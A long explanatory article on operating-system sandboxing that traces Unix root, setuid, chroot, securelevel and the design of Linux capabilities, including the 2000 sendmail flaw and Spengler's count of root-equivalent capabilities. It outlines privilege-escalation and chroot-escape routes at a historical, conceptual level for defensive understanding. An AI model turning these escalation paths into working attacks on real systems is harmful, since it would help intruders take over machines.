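# Operating-system sandboxing: Linux capabilities, FreeBSD jails and Solaris Zones compared

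## Unix root and the first attempts to confine programs

Operating-system sandboxing uses the operating system to limit what a running program can do, so that a faulty or hostile program damages only a small part of the machine. This is difficult on Unix and its relatives, including Linux, FreeBSD and Solaris, because a program running under the root account can read every file, stop every other program and alter the running operating system. Between 1999 and 2005, Linux added capabilities, FreeBSD added jails, and Solaris added process privileges and Zones to limit that power. Linux containers, which run much of today's server software, later combined the same ideas.

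### One test for everything

A running program is a process. It can compute in its own memory, but to reach the disk, the network or another process it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and grants or refuses each request. A process needs a system call to open a file or to send a signal, a short message that can stop another process.

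Every Unix account has a numeric user ID. Each process carries the user ID of the account it runs for, and each file carries its owner's user ID and a set of permission bits. *On the Security of UNIX* (Ritchie, 1977), a memorandum by one of the system's two creators, explains how the kernel uses them to control access. Nine bits record whether the owner, members of the file's group and everyone else may read, write or execute the file. When a process tries to open the file, the kernel applies the owner's bits if the user IDs match, the group's bits if only the groups match, and the last three bits otherwise.

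A process with user ID 0, which belongs to root, is exempt from these rules and passes every access check. *Jails* (Kamp and Watson, May 2000), the paper that introduced the FreeBSD facility, gives the test as "is the numeric uid equal to 0?" The same test controls access to privileged operations, which the kernel refuses to ordinary users whatever the permission bits on their files. These operations include mounting a file system (attaching the contents of a disk to the directory tree) and loading new code into the kernel. An ordinary user who types the command to delete everything from the top directory down gets an error message, as *Linux Capabilities* (Hallyn and Morgan, 2008) points out, but the same command run by root deletes the files.

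Some such power has to exist because administrators must back up other people's files and remove the accounts of users who have left, and the login program needs privilege to start each user's session under that user's own ID. Ritchie nonetheless called the super-user, as root is also known, "a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish on any protection scheme". Kamp and Watson objected that a great many programs run as root, which gives an attacker many places to look for a mistake, and that an administrator cannot delegate a small duty to a novice without handing over control of the entire machine.

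### Programs that run as root for anyone

Ordinary users sometimes need some of root's power. To change her password, a user has to alter a file that holds everybody's passwords in scrambled form, which she should not be able to write to directly. The Unix solution predates the modern form of this problem, and Bell Labs filed for a patent on it in July 1973 (Ritchie, 1979). *Protection of data file contents* uses the example of a file of computer-time accounts, in which users should be able to read only their own lines. Permission bits cannot express that rule because they grant access to the whole file or none of it.

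Ritchie added a set-user-ID (setuid) bit to each program file. When someone starts a program with this bit set, the process takes on the user ID of the program's owner for as long as it runs. The kernel uses this "effective" user ID in permission checks and also keeps the "real" user ID of the person who started the program. The accounting program can therefore open the private file without running as root, compare the real user ID with each record, and return only the matching line. Ritchie's 1977 example was a game whose players could update the score file only through the game.

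If the program's owner is root, though, the effective user ID becomes 0 and the one test always succeeds. Classic examples of these setuid-root programs are `passwd`, which changes passwords, and `ping`, which checks whether another computer answers. `ping` needs privilege because it builds its own network packets. Hallyn and Morgan showed this by copying `ping` as an ordinary user. The copy lost the setuid bit and failed with "Operation not permitted", but it worked when root ran it.

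`ping` needs only one of root's powers to send its packets, but it runs with all of them. If it has a buffer overflow, an error in which overlong input spills into neighbouring memory, an attacker can use the error to redirect the program to instructions of their choosing. Those instructions run with user ID 0, so they can start a command shell that gives the attacker full control of the machine.

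An attacker can misuse a setuid-root program without exploiting a memory error. Ritchie described an early `mail` program that ran setuid-root so that it could deliver to a file named `.mail` in anybody's directory. An attacker wrote a line in the format of the password file, defining a login with super-user power. In a directory open to all, such as `/tmp`, he then made a link called `.mail`, which was a second name for the real password file. He mailed the line to `/tmp/.mail`, the program delivered it into the password file, and he logged in as super-user. The program had used root's power to write to a file the sender chose, without checking whether the sender could have written there himself.

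In lecture slides, Bellovin (2016), a security researcher at Columbia University, calls setuid both a major step towards least privilege (giving each program only the power its task needs) and a serious risk if misused. Both judgements seem right, since the accounting program is a good example of least privilege and setuid-root `ping` is close to the opposite.

Attacking privileged programs is still a standard way to gain root access. *9-Year-Old Linux Kernel Flaw Enables Root Command Execution on Major Distros* (The Hacker News, May 2026) reported an error that had been in the Linux kernel since November 2016. The security firm Qualys wrote four exploits for it, aimed at the privileged programs `chage`, `ssh-keysign`, `pkexec` and `accounts-daemon`. These let an ordinary local user read the password file and the machine's private SSH keys, or run commands as root, on default installations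 of Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu. Although the error was in the kernel this time, the exploits relied on the privileged programs for the access they stole.

### Two ways to reduce root

Designers found two answers, and most of the later mechanisms use one or both.

One way to confine root is to split its power by operation, so that each kind of action is granted separately. If `ping` receives only CAP_NET_RAW, an attacker who takes it over can forge packets but cannot rewrite other people's files. Another way is to limit root's scope, which leaves most of its powers intact but restricts what they apply to. A web-hosting company can give a customer root inside a partition of the server, where he can install software and stop any of his own processes but cannot touch other customers' software or processes.

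The two approaches carry different risks. A process with CAP_NET_RAW has one power, but on an undivided system that power applies to the whole machine's network. Security then depends on whether an attacker can use one piece of root to obtain the rest. The hosting customer can do many things to a few objects, so security depends on whether the partition blocks every route out.

The word "capability" has two meanings. In computer science, a capability is a token that names an object and grants rights to it, usually called an object capability. *Linux Capabilities FAQ 0.2* (Tobotras, 1999) gives the example of a file descriptor, the number a process receives when it opens a file. The kernel uses the number to find an entry recording the file and the operations the process may perform on it. A process can turn a read-write token into a read-only one or pass it to another process, and the token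 grants no rights to any other file.

A Linux capability permits a type of operation rather than access to a particular object. CAP_CHOWN lets a process change the ownership of files in general, and the process cannot create a weaker version limited to one directory. The kernel stores each capability as a single bit and checks that bit where it used to check for user ID 0 (a separate section covers how programs acquire these bits). The name comes from POSIX 1003.1e, a draft standard that its committee abandoned after more than ten years. Other systems used the clearer term "privilege" for the same thing.

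### chroot: a smaller view of the files

The oldest attempt at limiting scope is a system call named `chroot`, for "change root". "Root" here means the root directory, `/`, at the top of the file tree, not the root account.

For each process, the kernel stores a root directory, where it begins looking up any path that starts with `/`. The `chroot` system call changes that directory. If a process changes its root to `/home/guest` and then opens `/etc/passwd`, the kernel opens `/home/guest/etc/passwd`. Paths that start with `/` can no longer reach files outside the new root, and child processes inherit the same root.

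Published histories long gave the wrong date for the chroot call. Kamp and Watson's paper, for example, quoted Marshall Kirk McKusick, a leading developer of BSD, Berkeley's variant of Unix. McKusick wrote that, according to the logs, Bill Joy added the call on 18 March 1982, about a year and a half before the release of 4.2BSD. He guessed that Joy wanted to build that release inside its own directory, using only the files in that tree. Security seemed an unlikely motive because the file-transfer server, which later relied on chroot, did not enter the source tree until January 1983.

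The call is older than that. Losh (2020), in *svn commit*, corrected the FreeBSD manual on 26 June 2020 to say that chroot appeared in Version 7 Unix, the Bell Labs release of 1979, and was in every Berkeley release from 3BSD on. McKusick agreed. Losh gave his evidence the next day in a blog post, *Whither chroot?* (bsdimp, 2020), which traces the same few lines of code from Version 7 to 4.2BSD. They check that the caller is root and, if so, move the pointer. The *chdir(2)* page of the Version 7 UNIX Programmer's Manual confirms that the call existed and that only the super-user could use it. Losh's two accounts differ on what Joy did that day in March. In the correction, Joy changed how the system generated the code that links programs to system calls. In the blog post, he moved existing code from one kernel file to another. In both accounts, he added nothing new. McKusick's guess may still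 describe how Berkeley used chroot, but it cannot explain why Bell Labs wrote it.

Only root may call `chroot` because programs trust what they find under `/etc`. A user who could choose their own `/` could put a forged password file in it and then run a setuid-root program there. A similar problem turned up in `sudo`, a setuid-root program that lets listed users run commands as root. Miller (2025) announced in *CVE-2025-32463* that `sudo`'s chroot option let an attacker run any command as root without being on the list. In *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned of reported attacks and said the flaw exposed systems that support `/etc/nsswitch.conf`, a file that sets where programs look up user names.

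In Version 7, a process could easily escape chroot through `..`, the name for the directory above, as Miles (1983) explained to a Unix mailing list in *chroot()*. System III and 4.1BSD fixed this by having the kernel return the same directory when a process in its root directory asks for `..`.

A root process could still escape a chroot. The current Linux manual's *chroot(2)* page lists three steps for doing so: make a directory `foo`, chroot into it, then move to `..`. Chroot changes the process's root directory but not its current directory, which is now outside the new root. The kernel stops `..` only at the root directory, and a process climbing from outside never reaches it. Files and directories that the process opened beforehand also stay open. FreeBSD blocked these escapes when it built jails. The Linux manual instead includes a warning that the call "is not intended to be used for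 any kind of security purpose".

Even a leak-proof chroot would hide only files. In *Security*, a message to a Unix newsgroup, Watt (1983) considered confining guests to a separate file tree and listed what they would still share with other users. User IDs are global to the kernel, so a guest with the same ID as an outside user could kill that user's processes with one system call, and a super-user inside the tree could kill anyone's. Guests could also use up processor time or change the settings of someone else's terminal. Watt proposed giving each environment its own range of user IDs, allowing no super-user in it, and removing the device files for disks, which let programs access data without going through the file tree. He also wondered whether running a second copy of Unix in a virtual machine would be simpler.

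A process under chroot can also connect wherever an outside process can. Kamp and Watson named processes and networking as the two spaces that chroot does not cover. USENIX's *Chroot*, a slide from a 2003 conference talk, adds the risks that a confined process will exhaust memory and disk or probe the kernel for flaws through its system calls. Probing is a risk whenever confined and unconfined programs share a kernel.

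### securelevel: less root for everybody

BSD systems also tried limiting root by operation. With securelevel, an administrator can block certain configuration and management functions even for root, so an intruder who becomes root cannot use them. The block lasts until someone restarts the machine into single-user mode, a maintenance state.

As Kamp and Watson observed, securelevel does not help with delegation. It takes the same operations away from every root process on the machine, so a hosting company cannot use it to give a customer some of root's powers while keeping the others for itself. Linux 2.0 also had a securelevel. Version 2.2 replaced it with capabilities, which could differ between processes. Tobotras explained how to imitate the old behaviour by removing a capability from all processes at once.

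The table gives the year in which each mechanism first appeared in a release.

| Year | Release | Mechanism | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Version 7 Unix | chroot | The directory where a process's paths begin |
| 1999 | Linux 2.2 | Linux capabilities | Root's power, by kind of operation |
| 2000 | FreeBSD 4.0 | Jails | Root's reach over files, processes and network addresses |
| 2002 | Linux 2.4.19 | Mount namespaces | Which mounted file systems a group of processes sees |
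| 2005 | Solaris 10 | Process privileges and Zones | Root's power by operation, and its reach by zone |
| 2005 | Linux 2.6.12 | seccomp | The system calls of a process that opts in, to a fixed handful |
| 2008 | Linux 2.6.24 | File capabilities | The pieces of root's power that a program file confers |
| 2012 | FreeBSD 9.0 | Capsicum | A program's access, to the object capabilities it holds |
| 2012 | Linux 3.5 | seccomp filters | System calls, by a list that the program supplies |
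| 2013 | Linux 3.8 | User namespaces for ordinary users | Root's power, to the namespace that a user creates |
| 2016 | OpenBSD 5.9 | pledge | A program's later system calls, to classes it declares |
| 2018 | OpenBSD 6.4 | unveil | The file paths that a program can still see |
| 2021 | Linux 5.13 | Landlock | A program's access to files, by rules it sets for itself |

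## Linux capabilities: how root's power was split and how a program gets its share

To confine processes, the kernel needs both a list of root's powers and a rule for which of them each process holds. The rule matters most when a process starts a new program, because a setuid-root program receives all of them at that point. Linux had the list in 1998 but no complete rule until 2008, and the stopgap it used at first let ordinary users become root.

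### The POSIX draft

POSIX is a family of standards for what Unix-like systems offer to programs. Draft 1003.1e proposed several security additions, including a set of independent capabilities to replace the all-powerful super-user. Hallyn and Morgan attribute its failure to the market. By the middle and late 1990s, the vendors of closed-source Unix systems were rivals in decline, and ratification slowed and then stopped. They add that the rise of Linux was connected with this. Both worked on Linux, and they offer no other cause.

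The Linux developers started without open access to the draft. Morgan (1997) aimed to make *Linux-Privs*, a specification for the Linux version, as compatible with POSIX as he could without that access. Around 1998, someone he does not name let him read a copy. Casey Schaufler, another developer, persuaded the committee to release the last draft electronically.

Morgan's specification took capabilities from POSIX, including CAP_CHOWN, CAP_KILL and CAP_SETUID, and added powers that POSIX did not cover, such as installing kernel modules and configuring network interfaces. The kernel developers merged capabilities into the 2.1 development series in 1998, according to *A bid to resurrect Linux capabilities*, a 2006 article on the Linux news site LWN. The feature therefore reached ordinary users with Linux 2.2.

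The kernel defined 31 capabilities by 2006, and a later edition of the Linux manual, man.cx's *capabilities*, lists 41. CAP_SETUID lets a process take on any user ID. CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets it ignore file permission bits, and CAP_SYS_MODULE lets it load code into the kernel. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers mounting file systems and dozens of other operations.

### What a process holds and what a file confers

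To start another program, a Unix process copies itself with the `fork` system call, and the copy then calls `exec`, which replaces the running program with one loaded from a file. The copy has the same capabilities as the original until `exec`, when the kernel recalculates them from the capability sets of the process and those of the program file. The table follows the definitions in the October 2025 edition of the manual page *capabilities(7)*.

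| Set | Belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Process | The capabilities that the kernel looks for when it checks a request |
| Permitted | Process | The capabilities that the process may switch on in its effective set |
| Inheritable | Process | The capabilities that the process can pass to a program whose file also lists them |
| Bounding | Process | A limit on what a file's permitted set can confer |
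| Ambient | Process | The capabilities that pass to a program whose file has no special marking |
| File permitted | Program file | Capabilities for anyone who runs the file, within the bounding set |
| File inheritable | Program file | Capabilities only for a process that has them in its own inheritable set |
| File effective | Program file | A single bit; if it is on, the program starts with its new capabilities switched on |

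A program can hold a capability in reserve by keeping it in its permitted set but not its effective set. Hallyn and Morgan give code for a modified `ping` that switches CAP_NET_RAW on to open its network socket, switches it off again, and finally deletes it from the permitted set. Switching it off guards against accidents, but an attacker who has taken over the program can switch it back on. Deleting it prevents this, though the attacker still has the socket that `ping` already opened.

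A process can drop capabilities from its permitted, effective and inheritable sets whenever it likes. It can never add one to its permitted set by its own action, so it has to run a program that confers it. Morgan's 1997 specification gives the rule for that moment:

```
new permitted = file permitted OR (process inheritable AND file inheritable)
```

AND keeps the capabilities that are in both sets, and OR keeps those that are in either. A capability in the file permitted set therefore goes to everybody who runs the file. A capability in the file inheritable set goes only to users whose processes already carry it, so an administrator can give a few people a power they can use only through one trusted program. Hallyn and Morgan argue for marking files because programs, rather than people, exercise privilege, so an administrator should grant it to programs that handle it properly.

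### The stopgap in Linux 2.2 and the sendmail flaw

Linux 2.2 checked capabilities and let processes change their own capability sets, but it had no way to attach capabilities to a program file. Every file's sets were therefore empty, so under the rule above a new program would get no capabilities, even when root ran it.

Morgan had to keep root working until files could carry capabilities. He gave every process a full inheritable set, as he later explained in an account of what went wrong. When root ran a program, or anyone ran a setuid-root program, the kernel treated the file's inheritable set as full too. The program received the capabilities that were in both sets, which was all of them. In all other cases the kernel treated the file sets as empty, so the program received none.

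This reproduced the old behaviour of root, except that the capabilities a setuid-root program received now also depended on the user's inheritable set. Any user could remove capabilities from that set. If a user removed CAP_SETUID and then started a setuid-root program, the program ran with all of root's powers except the ability to change its user ID freely.

`sendmail`, a widely used mail program, was one such program. It started as root and later called `setuid` to give up root's identity before acting for the user who had started it. Without CAP_SETUID it could not give up that identity completely, so it ran large pieces of code as root that its programmers had never meant to run that way. Van Dijk (2000) warned a security mailing list of this on 8 June in *local root on linux 2.2.15*, adding that some attackers already had a working exploit.

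Accounts differ on how the `setuid` call went wrong. According to Morgan, it failed, and `sendmail` never checked because the call had always worked for root. Sendmail (2000), the advisory from the program's security team, warns that checking would not have been enough. A process has a saved user ID as well as a real and an effective one. When an unprivileged process calls `setuid` with its own real ID, the call changes only the effective ID and reports success. Root's ID remains as the saved ID, and the process can switch back to it. Alan Cox, a leading kernel developer quoted in LinuxSecurity's *Linux Kernel 2.2.15 Security Advisory*, also said that the bug affected programs that checked whether the call succeeded.

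Morgan considers his explanation more accurate, but the POSIX text in the Sendmail advisory seems consistent with both accounts. Without CAP_SETUID, a process's request for its caller's ID only partly succeeds, while a request for an unrelated user's ID fails, so the two accounts may describe different calls.

The advisory lists kernels through 2.2.15 as affected and 2.2.16 as fixed. Van Dijk, writing before he had complete information, named 2.2.15 "and some earlier versions" and said Linux 2.0 was safe. Sendmail 8.10.2 added a test. After giving up root, it tried to become root again and refused to run if that worked. The Sendmail team still told users to replace the kernel, because any setuid-root program that tried to drop its privilege could have the same problem.

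Linux 2.2.16 started every process with an empty inheritable set. For root's programs and setuid-root programs, the kernel treated the file *permitted* set as full, so they received every capability regardless of what the user had removed. The fix took a few lines of code, but it "crippled" capabilities, in Morgan's word, because processes no longer had anything to inherit. LWN reported in 2006 that inheritance had been off for some time and that only a handful of programs used capabilities. Those programs started as root and dropped the powers they did not need.

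The flaw showed that, with any split of root's power, taking away part of a program's privilege can be worse than leaving all of it, if the program needs the missing part to give up the rest. Older programs cannot check which capabilities they hold before acting, as programs written for capabilities can. Morgan notes that later kernel features for withholding privilege have generally required privilege to use, so that an ordinary user cannot use them against a setuid-root program.

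### Capabilities on files

Linux 2.6.24 finally let program files carry capabilities in 2008. An administrator gives `ping` its one capability with this command:

```
setcap cap_net_raw=ep ./ping
```

The `p` puts CAP_NET_RAW in the file permitted set, and the `e` turns on the file effective bit. The kernel stores both in an extended attribute, which is labelled data that many file systems can keep alongside a file. Writing this attribute requires CAP_SETFCAP, because otherwise users could give their own programs any capability.

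In their 2008 paper, Hallyn and Morgan give the rules for `exec` as follows, with the process's inheritable and bounding sets unchanged:

```
new permitted = (bounding AND file permitted)
                OR (process inheritable AND file inheritable)

new effective = new permitted, if the file effective bit is on
                empty, otherwise
```

The effective bit exists for programs that predate capabilities. These programs have no code to switch capabilities on, so their capabilities must be on from the start. In *Making Root Unprivileged*, Hallyn calls it the "legacy bit" and explains that the kernel developers wanted newer programs to start with an empty effective set and switch on what they need.

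Morgan's 1997 formula had no bounding set. Linux 2.2.11 added one as a single setting for the whole machine, which an administrator could use, for example, to stop every process from loading kernel modules. Since Linux 2.6.25, each process has had its own bounding set, which its children inherit. A process needs CAP_SETPCAP to remove a capability from the set, and afterwards neither it nor any descendant can put the capability back. Hallyn and Morgan say that the developers made the bounding set per-process with containers in mind. Whoever sets up a container can, for instance, stop its processes from creating device files without affecting the rest of the machine.

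Distributions were slow to use file capabilities. Edge (2009), in *Filesystem capabilities in Fedora 10*, found that Fedora 10 had everything needed to support them but still shipped `ping` as a setuid-root program. When a developer proposed switching in the next release, others objected that people who compiled their own kernels might leave the feature out. Ulrich Drepper, a developer who had tried file capabilities on Fedora, called this "nonsense" because Fedora already depended on many other optional kernel features. Linux 2.6.33 removed the option to compile a kernel without file capabilities. Edge also reported Drepper's complaint that administrators who assigned capabilities to a program by hand had to do so again after every update.

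### Three runs of ping

Root kept its powers when Linux began to support capabilities on files. By default, the kernel still runs in what Hallyn and Morgan call legacy-fixup mode. When a process with user ID 0 runs a program, or anyone runs an ordinary setuid-root program, the kernel treats the file's permitted and inheritable sets as full and its effective bit as on. It then applies the same rules as for any other file.

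When an ordinary user with an empty inheritable set and a full bounding set runs `ping` as a setuid-root program, the kernel treats the file permitted set as full. Its overlap with the bounding set is also full, so `ping` gets every capability, with all of them switched on. When `ping` tries to open its raw socket, the kernel finds CAP_NET_RAW in the effective set and allows it. An attacker who took control of `ping` could also load code into the kernel, because the effective set includes CAP_SYS_MODULE.

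Now the administrator removes the setuid bit and marks the file with CAP_NET_RAW. The file permitted set contains only that capability, so the first half of the rule yields CAP_NET_RAW and the second half yields nothing. `ping` can still open its socket but keeps the user's own ID, so an attacker who takes it over gains only the power to forge packets. Hallyn and Morgan concede that a forged packet might do further damage by exploiting a flaw in another privileged program.

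In the last run, a process with CAP_SETPCAP removes CAP_NET_RAW from the bounding set and then starts `ping` for the same user. The file permitted set and the bounding set now share no capabilities, so the new permitted set is empty. When Hallyn and Morgan tried this in 2008, the marked copy started but could not open its socket, and gave the message "Operation not permitted". The setuid-root copy failed the same way.

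A current kernel does not let the marked copy start. If a file's effective bit is on and the process has not obtained every capability in the file permitted set, `exec` fails with EPERM, which produces the same message. In 2008 Hallyn and Morgan were only considering this check, which they wanted because the sendmail flaw had shown that an older program cannot detect that part of its privilege is missing. Without the effective bit, the check does not apply, so the program starts and has to inspect its own capability sets.

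The check also leaves out setuid-root files that carry no capabilities. According to *capabilities(7)*, a process that runs one gains every capability except those the bounding set masks. If the bounding set lacked CAP_NET_RAW, a setuid-root `ping` would start with all of root's other capabilities and then fail to open its socket. That is only a nuisance, but a program denied CAP_SETUID could fail as `sendmail` did in 2000. An ordinary user cannot arrange this alone, because changing the bounding set requires CAP_SETPCAP. Hallyn and Morgan still warn administrators to be careful about denying older programs a single capability in this way.

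A process can get around the bounding set, which masks only the file permitted set. `ping` still works without CAP_NET_RAW in the bounding set if that capability is in both the file inheritable set and the process's inheritable set. To confine a process permanently, someone must also empty its inheritable set. With both sets empty, no program that the process or its descendants run can give them capabilities, even if it is setuid root.

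### Passing a capability to another program

An administrator can also use the inheritable sets deliberately, to give a particular user a capability only when running a particular program. Hallyn and Morgan set up a student administrator who could delete other people's files. They put CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE in the file inheritable set of `rm`, the usual deletion command, and had the login software put it in the student's inheritable set. Because both sets contained the capability, the student could use `rm` to delete a file that belonged to root. When he tried to delete another with `unlink`, a different deletion command, the attempt failed with "Permission denied" because `unlink` did not have the capability in its file inheritable set. Other users could still run `rm`, but only with their ordinary rights.

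This arrangement works when the administrator knows in advance which program will need the power and can mark it. It works poorly for a process that has to run helpers. Suppose a launcher under an ordinary user ID holds CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, which allows a server to use the low-numbered network ports reserved for privileged programs. The launcher starts a shell script, and the script starts the server. The shell is not marked, so both halves of the 2008 rule give an empty set and the capability is lost as soon as the script begins. Adding the capability to the launcher's inheritable set does not help, because the shell's file inheritable set is still empty. Adding it to the shell's file permitted set would give it to everyone who used that shell.

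David Madore ran into the problem of unmarked programs in 2006, when almost every program on a Linux system was unmarked. According to LWN, his patch let an unmarked program keep whatever capabilities the process already had. Ted Ts'o, another kernel developer, objected that this weakened the whole model, in which an unmarked program should run without privilege.

The ambient set, which Linux 4.3 introduced, allows this kind of inheritance for capabilities that a process explicitly selects. A process can make a capability ambient only if it already has it in both its permitted and its inheritable sets. The current rules in *capabilities(7)* are:

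```
new ambient   = empty, if the file is privileged
                old ambient, otherwise

new permitted = (process inheritable AND file inheritable)
                OR (file permitted AND bounding)
                OR new ambient

new effective = new permitted, if the file effective bit is on
                new ambient, otherwise
```

The inheritable and bounding sets again stay the same. A file counts as privileged here if it has capabilities or if its setuid or setgid bit is set.

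In the example, the launcher adds CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE to its inheritable set and then to its ambient set. The shell is not a privileged file, so the ambient set survives. The capability enters the new permitted set through the last term of the rule. It also enters the new effective set, although the shell's effective bit is off. The same happens when the script starts the server.

If the script ran a `ping` that had its own marking, however, the kernel would clear the ambient set, and `ping` would receive only CAP_NET_RAW. By using the ambient set, the launcher gives up control over which programs receive the capability. Every unmarked program that the launcher or its descendants start will have the capability, including one that an attacker chooses, until a process in the chain drops it.

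### Running without a privileged root

Legacy-fixup mode also adjusts a process's capabilities when its user IDs change, because older programs rely on losing root's power when they leave user ID 0. If a process changes its effective ID from 0 to something else, the kernel empties its effective set. If none of its real, effective and saved IDs is still 0, the kernel empties the permitted and ambient sets as well. If the process changes its effective ID back to 0, the kernel copies the permitted set into the effective set.

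A server that starts as root can set "keep capabilities" to retain its permitted set, which it would otherwise lose, when it changes to an ordinary ID. It then drops the capabilities it does not need and switches the rest back on. This was useful before program files could carry capabilities, because it let a process with an ordinary ID hold a share of root's power.

Administrators can also turn off root's special treatment with per-process flags called secure-bits. SECBIT_NOROOT stops the kernel from granting capabilities to a process for running a setuid-root program or having user ID 0. SECBIT_NO_SETUID_FIXUP stops the kernel from adjusting a process's capability sets when its user IDs change between 0 and other values. Each flag has a matching flag that locks it permanently for the process and its descendants. Once both are on and locked, user ID 0 no longer brings capabilities, and a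 process can gain them only by running a file marked with capabilities.

The flags had existed for years as machine-wide settings, but the kernel provided no way to change them. Linux 2.6.26 made them usable by moving them to individual processes. Other kernel developers worried that this would break setuid-root programs or bring back the sendmail flaw. Morgan (2008) replied that setuid-root programs would still work, and that only a process with CAP_SETPCAP could make itself the parent of a group of processes in which they didn't work.

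Hallyn tried the flags on a Fedora 10 system to see how much software depended on a privileged root. He began with `sshd`, the server for remote logins, which did not run properly. After switching to an unprivileged user, `sshd` checked that it could not switch back, much as `sendmail` had begun doing in 2000. The check failed because, with SECBIT_NO_SETUID_FIXUP on, changing the user ID had not removed CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID (the equivalent for groups). Hallyn patched out the error. He admitted this was the wrong solution, but thought it tolerable because the kernel would recalculate the capabilities when `sshd` started the user's shell.

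The `passwd` program then refused to let Hallyn's new user administrator change someone else's password, because it checked for user ID 0 instead of a capability. As one workaround, Hallyn gave that administrator user ID 0, which no longer carried any capabilities. To start the whole machine in this mode, he patched its first process and set file capabilities on nearly forty programs or groups of programs. For brevity, he put every capability in the file inheritable set of most of them, so his prototype shows that Linux can run without a privileged root but gives less evidence of how finely an administrator could divide root's power.

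Root without capabilities also still owns root's files, which include most of the system's configuration. The kernel lets a process with user ID 0 write to those files under the ordinary owner permission bits, without checking capabilities. Hallyn and Morgan warn that this "impotent root user" can still do a lot of damage by altering files in `/etc`.

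## How much protection splitting root gave in practice

An attacker who takes over a program with one piece of root's power can sometimes use it to obtain the rest, even if the kernel checks every capability correctly. Kamp and Watson predicted this in 2000, along with two other problems. They were arguing for jails, so they had a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of splitting root. Experience with Linux has since tested all three predictions.

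### Kamp and Watson's objections

Kamp and Watson criticised fine-grained access controls in general and expected administrators to struggle with them. More settings take more time and create more chances for mistakes. They thought a frustrated administrator would either leave everything open because the controls were too much trouble, or trust a system that was not secure. A niche industry already sold tools for managing such controls.

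They also objected that privileges which look separate often imply one another. For example, a backup program that may read any file but has no other special power can read the keys and passwords that the system uses to identify people. Whoever controls the program can then log in as any user. Some operating systems similarly separated the power to manage the machine from the power over its audit records, but on several of them a manager could give himself the auditing power. A partial privilege is root-equivalent if a program that holds it can obtain all the others.

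Lastly, programs would need rewriting. Many privileged programs check that they are running as root before they do anything else, and programmers would have to replace that check. A privileged program that starts other programs would also need new code to give up the right privileges first, and the rules for doing this differed between systems.

### The work for programmers and administrators

Programs such as `sendmail`, `sshd` and `passwd` did need rewriting to handle a root account that lacked some of its powers. Linux offers a partial remedy for programs that nobody can change. Kerrisk (2025) explains in his training slides, *Linux Capabilities and Namespaces*, that an administrator can leave an old program setuid root and attach a short list of capabilities to its file, with the effective bit on. The kernel then grants only the capabilities on the list. However, the process keeps root's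 user ID, so it can still write to the many system files that root owns.

Some programmers doubted that capabilities were worth the effort. When Kerrisk criticised them on LWN in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN* (2012), one reader replied that anyone prepared to rewrite a program should split it up instead. The developers of OpenSSH, the standard remote-login software, had done this by giving the privileged work to a small separate process. The method works on any Unix system and needs no new kernel feature.

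Administrators have to find out which capabilities a program needs, and there is no reliable way to look this up. Kerrisk, who maintained the Linux manual pages for many years, suggests starting with the pages for the system calls the program makes. The administrator can also run the program without capabilities under `strace`, a tool that records system calls, and look for calls that fail with the error EPERM. Other problems cause the same error, however, and in extreme cases Kerrisk advises reading the kernel source. One administrator in LWN's *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN"* had tried for hours, without success, to let a Java program use the reserved network ports. The same person disliked that capabilities are stored in extended attributes, which an ordinary file listing doesn't show, although it does show which programs are setuid.

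Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, has the same problem. It sets no default list of capabilities, and according to *KubeCap* (2026), a container may keep whatever its runtime (the software that starts it) grants unless someone explicitly removes the excess. The danger comes from the capabilities a program has but does not need. The paper's framework tries to eliminate these by analysing program code and using a language model to help infer rules. Finding the right set of capabilities is still a research problem twenty-six years after Kamp and Watson remarked on the tools industry, which is good evidence for their objection about administration.

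### Capabilities that lead to full root

Brad Spengler, the developer of the grsecurity security patches for Linux, examined the objection about linked privileges in most detail. In *False Boundaries and Arbitrary Code Execution*, he took each of the 35 capabilities in Linux 2.6.37 and asked whether an attacker who fully controlled a non-root process with only that capability could gain all of root's power.

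Spengler's total changed as readers wrote in. On 3 January 2011, dave (2011) quoted a first count of 18 out of 35 to a security mailing list, in *Capabilities systems considered harmful*. LWN's *Spengler* (2011), which was drawing comments by 5 January, gave 20. Spengler kept adding readers' suggestions and withdrew a mistaken claim of his own, and the total in his text is now 19. By any of these counts, about half of the capabilities were root-equivalent.

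| Spengler's finding | Capabilities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to full root in general | 16 | CAP_SYS_ADMIN, CAP_SYS_MODULE, CAP_SETUID, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE |
| Leads to full root in some situations | 3 | CAP_SETGID, CAP_FSETID, CAP_IPC_OWNER |
| Very likely to lead to root in practice | 3 | CAP_NET_RAW, CAP_NET_ADMIN, CAP_KILL |
| No route known to him | 13 | CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, CAP_SYS_TIME, CAP_SYSLOG |

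Kamp and Watson's backup program would need CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH, which lets a process read any file, and Spengler put that capability among the 16. CAP_NET_RAW, which `ping` needs, is safer but not harmless. Splitting root worked most clearly for servers that need only a low-numbered port, since Spengler knew of no way to get from CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE to root.

Counting capabilities gives each one equal weight, though, and real programs use some far more than others. Spengler therefore also listed the services on one of his machines that needed any capability after starting up. All nine held at least one root-equivalent capability, and eight held CAP_SETUID. Services such as `cron`, which runs scheduled jobs, and `sshd` need CAP_SETUID because they act for many different users, but a process that can take on any user ID can take on root's.

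Spengler looked at one machine and left out programs that an administrator runs only briefly. He also noted that the part of a service with the dangerous capability may not be exposed to the network. Some LWN readers were suspicious of his motives. One accused him of frightening people into using grsecurity and complained that he gave no real-world example of anyone misapplying capabilities. Others defended the review as tedious work that somebody needed to do.

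### What a root-equivalent capability still prevents

The strongest replies challenged Spengler's assumption that the attacker fully controls the process, since many bugs give an attacker much less control. For example, a flaw in a server might let an attacker choose which file it writes to, but not run his own code. He could write to the password file if the server ran as root, but the kernel would refuse the write if the server ran under an ordinary user ID and held only CAP_SETUID. CAP_SETUID could in principle lead to root, but the attacker has no way to make the server use it, so he would need a second flaw.

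LWN's readers disagreed about how much this matters. One thought capabilities were a modest improvement over setuid root because they turn some break-ins into crashes. He suggested that stopping even one bug in a hundred would be worthwhile, but that figure was hypothetical, and nobody in the discussion had measured the real one. The PaX Team, whose memory-protection patches Spengler was recommending, replied that the comparison should assume the same bug in both cases. They argued that once an attacker can run code in a process, a capability that eventually leads to root offers no protection.

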